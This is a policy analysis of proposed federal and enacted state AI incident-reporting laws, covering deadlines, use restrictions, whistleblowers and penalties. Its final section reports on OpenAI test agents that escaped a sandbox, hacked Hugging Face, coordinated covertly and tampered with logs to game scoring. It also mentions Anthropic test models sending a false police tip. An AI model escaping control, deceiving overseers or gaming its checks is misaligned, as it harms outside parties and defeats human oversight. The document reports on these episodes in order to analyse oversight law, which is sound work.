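H.R. 9477 gives developers seven days to report from when they know or reasonably believe that reportable activity has occurred. The bill requires the Commerce Department to set a shorter deadline for an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours from when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

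The difference in wording could matter as much as the number of days. Suppose an engineer notices a large unauthorized download of model weights on March 10 but assumes it is a faulty backup. On March 12, the security team concludes that someone stole them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the report is probably due on March 13, because the company had the important facts on March 10. Under H.R. 9477, the company can argue that it did not believe a theft had occurred until March 12, which would make the report due on March 19. The FRONTIER Act's standard is better because a company can't delay the deadline by being slow to draw an obvious conclusion.

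Read literally, the Act might require developers to report the most urgent incidents only to the police, because its 72-hour reporting duty applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule. The sponsors probably wanted the Commerce Department to receive those reports too.

Neither deadline limits how long an incident can go unnoticed. Hoefer distinguishes when an incident occurs from when the company detects it and when the company reports it. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticized the delay. Even if both bills had been law and covered the episode, Anthropic would not have missed a reporting deadline during the two months before it noticed.

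The government would need the dates of both the incident and its discovery to measure such delays. The FRONTIER Act requires reports to include the incident date, while H.R. 9477 requires the date or approximate period of discovery. Congress should require both dates. Under either bill, the Commerce Department could ask for the missing one.

Companies also depend on other people to notice failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38 percent of incidents. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, though the department would not have to review these reports. H.R. 9477 has no public channel.

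The public channel may attract fewer reports than its sponsors hope. In a European survey cited by Wei and Heim, 81 percent of consumers who reported problems with products went to the retailer or service provider, and only 10 percent went to a government agency. The Act partly addresses this by requiring developers to publish a way for people to contact them.

### After a report arrives

| | H.R. 9477 | FRONTIER Act |
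|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Every frontier developer |
| Normal deadline | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Updates | Required when material information emerges | "As necessary" |
| Notice to Congress | Within 30 days, or 48 hours if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Yearly, in anonymized and aggregated form |
| State attorneys general | No right to see reports | Can opt in to receive them |
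| Freedom of Information Act | Reports exempt | No specific exemption for incident reports |
| Use against the company | Restricted | Not restricted |
| Maximum civil penalty | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |

Both bills let a company file an incomplete report and add to it later. Wei and Heim suggest this approach for severe incidents because officials can decide whether to respond while the company is still investigating. H.R. 9477 requires a more detailed report, which must describe any known attacker, weakness or safeguard failure, and any suspected implications for national security. The FRONTIER Act requires only the date of the incident, an explanation of why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything else the department requires by regulation.

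In the example of the stolen weights, if the department received the report on March 19, H.R. 9477 would require it to tell Congress by April 18, or by March 21 if serious harm was imminent. The notice would go to ten people: the Speaker of the House, the Senate majority leader, the minority leader of each chamber, and the chairs of six committees. The senior minority-party members of those committees would not receive it. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, lists evidence that a model can improve itself among the matters Congress would hear about within 48 hours, but the bill applies that deadline only if there is also an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

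Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress might learn of the theft only as part of a total in an annual report. The first report would be due by January 1, 2028, and would leave out anything that might compromise a trade secret, a company's security or public safety. But state attorneys general who opted in would receive the incident reports themselves, the summaries of risk from internal use, and apparently the reports from the public.

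These attorneys general could also sue a developer that failed to report, which would give the Act some force even if federal officials were reluctant to enforce it. But a federal lawsuit over the same violation would block or pause theirs. A U.S. attorney general who wanted to be lenient with a company could therefore sue first and pursue the case slowly.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department order a new assessment of a very large developer after an incident or, if the danger meets the Act's test, issue an emergency order. H.R. 9477 would let the department subpoena witnesses and records and require "corrective action" to enforce the reporting rules, but wouldn't give it any new power to make a company fix the model.

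### The use restriction in H.R. 9477

Under H.R. 9477, nobody could demand a report or use it as evidence in any civil, criminal or administrative case against the company that filed it. The same protection would cover material the company created solely to prepare the report. A separate clause would prohibit federal, state and local governments from using the information in the report to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it.

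The bill makes three exceptions. Agencies can use the information to prevent or respond to a risk to national security or public safety. The Commerce Department can use it to enforce the reporting duty. And anyone can still hold the company liable for the incident itself using information "obtained independently of the report".

The last exception preserves many lawsuits. If criminals used the stolen weights to attack a hospital, the hospital could demand the company's server logs and internal emails, because the company did not create them solely for the report. It could not demand the report itself, which might explain in two pages what the hospital would need months to work out from the logs and emails. The hospital might also not know whom to sue, since the report would be confidential.

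What the government could do is less clear. Suppose an official reads about a suspicious download in a report and then subpoenas the log of that download from the company. The log is a separate document, but the official knew to ask for it only because of the report. When prosecutors compel a witness to testify under immunity, courts make the prosecutors prove that their other evidence came from a wholly independent source. H.R. 9477 doesn't say whether the same rule would apply. If the rule did apply, an agency might prefer not to read the reports, for fear of spoiling a later case.

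The ban on using information "to regulate" also conflicts with the exception for preventing risks to public safety, because most regulation of dangerous technology has that purpose. If ten reports showed that the same kind of monitoring software kept failing, an agency could cite the exception and require better monitoring. A company could reply that Congress had prohibited exactly this kind of regulation.

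The constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals, so companies can't use it to refuse to answer. Congress could therefore require these reports without offering companies any protection in return.

### Candor and accountability

The main argument for the restriction is that a useful report exposes the company to legal risk. A candid account explains what failed, which safeguards fell short and what engineers knew at the time. Hoefer observes that this information would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends legal safe harbors, including liability protection for companies that voluntarily report near misses.

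Mandatory reporting doesn't remove this problem, because a company may be the only one that knows about an incident. Suppose lawsuits over a serious failure would cost a company $100 million if the facts came out, and there is a 10 percent chance that outsiders will discover a failure the company hides. If they did, the company would also owe a $400 million penalty for hiding it (200 days at $2 million a day). The expected cost of hiding the failure is 0.1 × ($100 million + $400 million), or $50 million, which is half what the lawsuits would cost if the company disclosed it.

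If filing a report made the company certain to lose the lawsuits, reporting would cost $100 million, and a company that cared only about money would stay silent. Under the use restriction, the report would not help the plaintiffs, so reporting would cost only 0.1 × $100 million, or $10 million, and the company would report.

Congress could get a similar result by making incidents harder to hide, for example through stronger safeguards for whistleblowers or random inspections of companies' logs. If the chance of discovery were 25 percent, the expected cost of concealment would be $125 million, and the company would do better to report even without protection. But these measures would do less than protection to improve the reports themselves, because a company that expects its report to be used against it in court can meet the deadline with a few vague paragraphs written by lawyers.

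There is also some evidence that fear of consequences makes companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent on average, possibly by deterring unsafe practices. The FRONTIER Act could have a similar effect, since attorneys general would receive the reports and the Act doesn't restrict how they use them. A rule like the one in H.R. 9477 might weaken this effect.

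Wei and Heim also found that few reporting systems succeed at both learning and punishment, because the two goals call for opposite designs. They suggest that governments might need a separate system for each. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that the European Union's aviation rules require people to file reports and generally protect them from punishment when they do.

A narrower restriction than the one in H.R. 9477 would probably work best. Congress could bar the use of reports in lawsuits and penalty cases over the incident itself, but let agencies use them freely to write rules and order repairs. A company worries most about costs that fall on it alone. A new safety rule would also apply to competitors that had reported nothing, so the prospect of one should discourage candor less than the prospect of a lawsuit or penalty. The protection should end if the company lied in its report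 or deliberately filed it late. H.R. 9477 would protect a late report as fully as a prompt one, although the company could still be fined for the delay.

### Trade secrets and security

An incident report could reveal how a company trains and monitors its models and how someone got past its defenses. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead companies to report less than they should. H.R. 9477 addresses this concern by exempting reports from the Freedom of Information Act and from state and local disclosure laws. Under the bill, filing a report also does not waive trade secret protection or attorney-client privilege.

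The FRONTIER Act exempts its auditors' assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act, but not incident reports. The existing exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information would probably protect much of the content of incident reports, but officials would have to consider each request separately. State attorneys general would also hold copies, which would be subject to their own states' public records laws. The lack of a specific exemption for incident reports looks like an oversight, since the Act calls the reporting channel confidential and limits access to federal personnel with a specific need to know. The need-to-know wording closely follows a California statute reproduced by Counsel Stack.

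Hackers are a bigger threat than records requests. A company that reports within 72 hours may not have fixed the weakness yet, so anyone who stole a set of recent reports could learn from them how to break into several AI companies. Each additional copy increases the risk. If 30 state offices held the reports and each had an independent 1 percent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 percent. The federal department could instead let state officials read the reports on a secure federal system. Neither bill sets a specific security standard. H.R. 9477 gives the department 180 days to write procedures, while the FRONTIER Act requires it to take "all necessary precautions".

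Companies cannot learn from each other's incidents if the reports are kept too secret. If one company discovered that its agents could disable a common monitoring tool, every other company using the tool would need to know, but neither bill requires the department to warn them. Wei and Heim note that sharing information about security vulnerabilities is risky, while sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning. The department could therefore share the lessons from a model's misbehavior quickly and withhold the details of a break-in until companies had fixed the weakness.

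Removing company names from these warnings would help only a little, because there are so few frontier developers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative descriptions with standard categories, each broad enough to contain many reports. With perhaps a dozen incidents a year, the categories would have to be so broad that engineers might learn nothing useful from them.

### Compelled speech

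Developers could also argue that mandatory disclosure violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts have generally allowed governments to require factual, uncontroversial statements from businesses more readily than opinions.

In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked a state requirement that online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful content. The court objected that California was forcing companies to give opinions on a contested subject, and it did not matter that the reports would go to the state and not the public.

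Most of what the two federal bills require is easier to defend. For example, the date when someone stole model weights is a fact, and a theft has little to do with what a company wants to say. Developers would have a better argument against the parts that require judgment. H.R. 9477 would make them describe suspected implications for national security and decide whether a model's research abilities "could have serious implications" for the country. The FRONTIER Act would make them explain why an event counts as a critical safety incident.

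Congress could reduce this risk by asking developers only for facts, such as dates, logs and test results, and leaving the Commerce Department to judge their importance. But the department would not get the engineers' explanation of why a failure worried them, which might be the most useful part of the report.

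## How do state reporting rules compare with the federal proposals?

California has required frontier developers to report some incidents since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The two newer laws set the same 72-hour deadline as the FRONTIER Act. All three states generally require developers to report a theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury, while both federal reporting bills would require a report either way.

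### Three laws from one template

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the vetoed bill would have imposed strict liability on developers and a 72-hour reporting deadline, while SB 53 allows 15 days and lets developers write their own safety procedures. Newsom called the new law a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

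New York Governor Kathy Hochul approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The original set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*), and the amendment cut both by 90 percent.

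Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of this kind and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The audits and the duty to publish a safety framework begin on January 1, 2028. The Act does not apply that date to incident reporting, so that duty should begin with the rest of the law in January 2027, although a list in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be read as giving it the 2028 date.

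California's full provisions are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the enacted text. Illinois's are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and New York's are in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Assembly companion to the amendment that Hochul signed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Act | H.R. 9477 | FRONTIER Act |
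|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Not law | Not law |
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Developers of models above 10^26 operations |
| Theft of weights | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | Yes, and credible attempts | Yes |
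| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | Yes, and a model's attempts to escape control | Yes |
| Near misses | No | No | No | Some | No |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Shorter than usual; Commerce would set it | 24 hours |
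| Who receives normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Maximum fine for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |
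| Who can face that fine | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers | Any designated developer | Any frontier developer |
| First anonymized summary | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 | None required | By January 1, 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for safety staff | None in the Act | Yes, for safety staff | None | None in the reporting and audit sections |

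### Theft without injury

California counts unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and it applies the same condition to loss of control. New York and Illinois use the same wording. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act closely follows the state definition but doesn't require death or injury for either type of incident.

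Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a company's best model in January. In June, criminals who have obtained a copy use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Under the state laws, the theft becomes reportable only when the patient dies, and the reporting period starts only when the company learns that its stolen model contributed to the death, which it may never find out. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to report the theft within 72 hours of learning about it, perhaps early enough for officials to warn likely targets.

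The injury condition also produces some strange results. A developer would have to report a frontier model that escaped its operators' control while running a warehouse robot and broke a worker's arm, but might not have to report the same model if it copied itself to a server abroad and hurt nobody. The Anthropic test models that filed visa applications on a real government website and sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police hurt nobody, so no state would have required Anthropic to report those episodes as losses of control.

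All three states also cover a model that deceives its developer, on the same terms as the FRONTIER Act and without an injury condition.

There is a reasonable case for requiring companies to report a loss of control only if it causes injury, because none of the three states defines "loss of control" and a broad reading could cover ordinary errors. The case for the same condition on stolen weights is much weaker, because thefts of frontier models should be rare, they are fairly easy to define, and the company can't undo them.

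California's annual review of SB 53 may not fix this. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the law doesn't require it to review the definition of an incident. New York's new office has more freedom because it can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It might try to require reports of thefts that have injured nobody, though a developer could object that this would rewrite the legislature's definition.

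### Cyberattacks with a person in charge

The states and the FRONTIER Act also treat cyberattacks differently. Suppose an extortion gang directs a model, step by step, to write a computer worm that does $2 billion of damage, and the gang couldn't have found the code elsewhere.

The gang's cyberattack probably isn't a critical safety incident in the three states. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It covers a cyberattack only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the gang supervised every step. The FRONTIER Act also covers help building cyber weapons, so the developer would have to report the attack.

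This gap could matter as much as the one for stolen weights. Criminals usually want to choose their own targets and collect their own ransoms, so many AI-assisted attacks will have a person in charge.

### Fifteen days and 72 hours

California's 15-day reporting period is five times as long as 72 hours, and it may also start later. If a company has strong evidence on March 1 that its model escaped control and injured someone, but its investigators don't confirm this until March 5, the 15 days may not start until March 5.

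Under Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the report is due at noon on March 4, because the company had enough facts on March 1 to form a reasonable belief. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, so the company could argue that it discovered the incident on March 5 and has until March 20. Under H.R. 9477, the report would be due on March 8 or March 12, depending on when the company came to believe the incident had happened.

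Under New York's law, the reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it has facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. The legislature probably meant whichever comes first, since the second starting point would otherwise have almost no effect. But because the law says only "or", a developer might claim that it can use whichever comes later.

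California's longer deadline is less of a concern than it appears, because all three states require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The three states also define an incident in the same way, so from January 2027 a developer that must report an incident in California within 15 days will normally have to report it in Illinois within 72 hours. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but the leading models will all meet that condition.

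The FRONTIER Act would therefore do little to speed up the reports developers already owe the states. It would mainly cover kinds of incidents that the states leave out, and the reports would go to a federal department.

### What silence would cost

These states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their fines apply only to large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Under SB 53, a lab with $400 million in revenue must report a death that its model caused, but the law sets no penalty if it doesn't. Fisher Phillips described SB 53 as sparing smaller companies from immediate obligations, but they still have to report incidents.

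New York's original definition would have covered more of these labs. It applied to models with computing costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains that the amendment replaced this test with one based on revenue.

The FRONTIER Act's fines for failing to report would apply to every frontier developer. The Act would also classify more companies as "large" than the state laws do. For example, a lab with $200 million a year in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would need a published framework and a yearly audit under the Act, but it isn't a large developer under any of the three states' laws.

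The maximum fines differ even more. A large company that hid an incident for 200 days could be fined up to $1 million in each of the three states for a first violation, or $3 million in all. The maximum would be $200 million under the FRONTIER Act and $400 million under H.R. 9477, because both bills count each day separately. The state laws do not provide for daily fines for failing to report an incident.

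A state fine of $3 million would do little to deter a company from hiding a serious incident. The company in the earlier example faces $100 million in lawsuits and a 10 percent chance of discovery, so the fine raises its expected cost of hiding the incident from $10 million to only $10.3 million. Large developers may comply anyway, to avoid a public lawsuit by an attorney general or because they think it's right.

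### Who receives the reports

In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. New York is setting up an office to receive them within its banking and insurance regulator. In Illinois, reports go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

State officials may pass the reports on to the federal government, but they don't have to. In California and Illinois, they must first consider the risk to trade secrets and security. A report about a model that helped someone make a nerve agent could therefore reach California officials without reaching the federal laboratories that know most about nerve agents. Under either federal bill, the Commerce Department would receive such a report directly.

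Another gap in California's SB 53 is that it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a contract for a classified system prohibited the developer from telling outsiders about a failure, the state would probably not learn of it. A federal law could require developers to report such failures through classified channels.

The three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't expressly do, but none of them has a use restriction like the one in H.R. 9477. A records exemption stops a journalist from requesting a report, but it doesn't necessarily stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its copy. In Illinois, every report also goes to the official who can sue the company, so developers there have the most reason to let their lawyers write the reports.

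### Whistleblowers

California protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

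These rules partly make up for the narrow definition of an incident. If thieves took a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the company would not have to report the theft. But the law would still protect a member of its security team who reasonably believed that the company's handling of the model posed such a danger and reported this to the attorney general.

The protection doesn't cover an engineer or lawyer outside the safety team who finds the problem. It also doesn't cover reports to the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office must run the incident reporting system. In either case, the employee would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

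A covered employee in California can sue a company that retaliates, and the court can award attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that the warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the warning. Illinois copied the ban on retaliation but not these remedies. Its Act creates no private right to sue, so an employee would have to sue under the state's older Whistleblower Act. The Illinois Act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employees' reports from public disclosure if they were "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 is a general clause about duties under other laws.

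New York's Act has no whistleblower section. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists whistleblower protections among the duties that the three states impose, but employees in New York depend on the state's general labor law. The U.S. House text of H.R. 9477 doesn't mention whistleblowers either, which is a serious omission in a bill about events that only a company's staff may know about. Congress could adopt California's whistleblower protections and extend them to all employees and contractors.

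### When a federal rule would count

SB 53 lets California accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. The federal rule must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require reports to California.

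A developer that wants to use the federal rule declares this to the office. Following the federal rule then satisfies the state's incident-reporting section, and breaking the federal rule also breaks California law. California could therefore fine a large developer for violating a federal reporting law that federal officials had chosen not to enforce. Even voluntary federal guidance could become binding if the office designated it and the developer chose to follow it.

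The FRONTIER Act would probably qualify, because its normal deadline is shorter than California's and its definition of an incident is broader. H.R. 9477 is a closer case. Its seven-day limit is stricter than California's 15 days, but the Commerce Department would set the deadline for urgent dangers, and California would presumably want a 24-hour deadline. S. 2938 couldn't qualify, because it doesn't require incident reporting.

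New York has a similar provision, but a developer that uses the federal route must send the state a copy of each report at the same time. This condition is sensible because it adds almost no work for the company and keeps state officials informed. New York's 72-hour deadline would also prevent H.R. 9477 from qualifying as a federal route unless the Commerce Department used its power under the bill to require reports sooner than seven days.

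In Illinois, following a designated federal rule would count as compliance with the whole Act, including the parts on frameworks and audits. But the federal rule must require independent audits of both a company's risk assessments and its incident reporting, so H.R. 9477 would not qualify. The FRONTIER Act might qualify, though its yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework, which may not cover every incident report.

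These provisions will matter only if Congress leaves the state laws in place. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it.

### What the states do not require

None of the three states requires government testing before or after a model's release. Officials have no right to run a model or see its weights, and cannot order a company to delay or withdraw a model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and a large developer must include summaries of its own risk assessments. H.R. 9477 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities as such, which the states don't.

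New York and Illinois have a rule that resembles licensing. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the program's costs. But the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contact details, so a developer can file one however dangerous its model is. The fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

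California and New York require companies to describe their approach to outside assessment in their frameworks, but they don't require an outside audit. Illinois does require one, and it closely resembles the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit. The federal version would give auditors access to staff and computer systems, while Illinois gives them only the "materials" they reasonably need. The states have no counterpart to the FRONTIER Act's licensed IVOs.

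Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. It called the law foundational but limited, and questioned whether a law centered on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. SB 53 falls short even by the narrower standard of a disclosure law, because its reporting rules leave out most thefts of model weights.

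Crowell & Moring argued that the three states have effectively created a national compliance standard. State lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the U.S. AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Developers also sell much the same models in every state, so people in Texas can read a framework published for California. The description is fair for publication and basic incident reports. But there is no national standard for testing, and no state can give federal agencies a right to see what it receives.

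### California's first year

No official count of incident reports was due by early December 2026. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary each year "beginning January 1, 2027". The first one may come later in 2027, since the same law sets other deadlines as "on or before" a date. The public records exemption keeps the individual reports from the public.

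Companies' frameworks are easier to find because large developers must post them online. But the number of frameworks is weak evidence of SB 53's effect, because the legislature found that the major developers had already published theirs voluntarily. Starting in 2026, SB 53 made large developers subject to fines for breaking their own frameworks, though only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

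Attorney General Rob Bonta said in February that his office was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He also discussed an investigation into sexualized images made by xAI's chatbot, Grok, over which his office had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in January. Those images aren't the kind of catastrophic risk that SB 53 covers, so the case is weak evidence of how the state enforces that law. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

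The first summary will be hard to interpret. If it lists no incidents, that could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies hid what did happen, or that the injury condition excluded it. The attorney general must start publishing a similar summary of whistleblower reports at the same time, and comparing the two could help. If employees sent a dozen warnings in a year when companies reported no incidents, the legislature would have good reason to reconsider what counts as an incident.

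## Which rules would have covered the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A California official said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The FRONTIER Act and H.R. 9477 probably would have required a report if they had been law, but OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly before either report would have been due. A report could have been more useful in May or early July, when OpenAI's staff first saw agents getting around their restrictions.

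### What happened

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part. OpenAI meant to confine both to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open access to the internet.

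On July 8 and 9, agents got onto the internet through flaws in an internal service for downloading software. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test, found login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online, and broke into its production systems between July 11 and July 13. They took control of parts of the company's computing infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

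The agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised inside the download service. OpenAI let three outside researchers study this, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents used the board from July 7 to July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, partly by tampering with logs.

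On July 19, agents attacked OpenAI's own research computers. One group used a publicly known flaw to take over the machine it was running on and move to others. In a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found keys left behind by the earlier agents and used them to become administrators of a group of research computers. They also changed network settings in a way that may have exposed some of OpenAI's research systems to the internet. These attacks set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover the Hugging Face break-in, though they played no part in the break-in itself.

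| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it then |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet against OpenAI's rules | An internal OpenAI team |
| June 27 | An alert reveals agents scanning the research network | On-call staff, who advise that the test can continue |
| July 5 | Agents turn out to have administrator control of the download service | OpenAI's incident responders |
| July 6 | OpenAI reports the flaw in the service | JFrog, the company that makes the software |
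| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stops the attack itself |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents | The public |
| July 19 | An alert reveals the attack on OpenAI's research computers | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its models' involvement | The public |

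OpenAI also notified law enforcement and other government authorities, according to a company statement cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The statement gave no date.

### California's law

SB 53 was the only one of these rules in force in July. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that none of them triggered the law.

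The main obstacle to coverage was the injury condition. The agents left their sandbox and attacked another company without OpenAI's knowledge, which is a loss of control in any ordinary sense, but nobody was hurt. An earlier version of SB 53 would probably have covered the break-in. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists an amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* attributes the injury condition to the new amendments.

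A better argument is that OpenAI had to report the agents' deception, which is reportable even if no one is injured. The law covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, unless this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of practice targets, but the agents were forging administrator credentials and tampering with logs on systems that OpenAI used to control and score them. On a natural reading, the exclusion does not apply, although KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

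The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The attack, which hundreds of agents carried out unsupervised over several days, is fairly good evidence of that. OpenAI could reply that these agents lacked the safeguards of its commercial products and attacked only to pass a test. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but less certain than the press coverage suggests.

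It made no difference that the main model was for internal use. According to Counsel Stack's copy of California's statute, the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident was associated with internal use, so the legislature clearly expected such reports. Like the FRONTIER Act, California's law requires large developers to submit regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state might have learned about the agents this way, but only if OpenAI had assessed the danger and described it in a summary.

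### New York's law and the federal bills

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force in July 2026. Its definition of an incident matches California's, so the same obstacle and the same argument about deception would have applied, but with a 72-hour deadline.

H.R. 9477 fits the break-in best. It covers a model's attempts to get around safeguards or gain unauthorized access to systems, even if no one is hurt and the developer hasn't released the model. The bill excludes behavior in tests only if the sole cause was an evaluation designed to produce that behavior. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to produce hacking inside a sandbox, so the exclusion should not cover agents that left the sandbox and hacked a real company. However, the Commerce Department would first have had to designate OpenAI's models, including a research prototype the department might not have known about.

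The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the break-in as a loss of control. A loss of control counts under the Act even if nobody is injured, and the Act's exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception. OpenAI might have argued that it never lost control because it could stop the agents at any time, and it did stop the tests soon after it investigated the July 19 alert. But the ability to stop an agent is of little use while nobody knows that it has escaped, and these agents had been on the internet for more than a week. The July 19 attack on OpenAI's own computers would also have counted, since the Act does not require harm to an outsider.

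S. 2938 would not have required a report, although its broad definition of an adverse AI incident easily covers the break-in. The bill's ban on deployment would not have applied to the research model either, because OpenAI never offered it to anyone outside the company.

### When the reports would have been due

The deadlines depend on when OpenAI knew enough to have to report. The safest date for the Hugging Face break-in is July 20, when the company found evidence connecting its agents to the break-in. But OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet around May 26, and on July 5 they found that agents had taken over the download service. If those earlier events were reportable, their deadlines would have come sooner.

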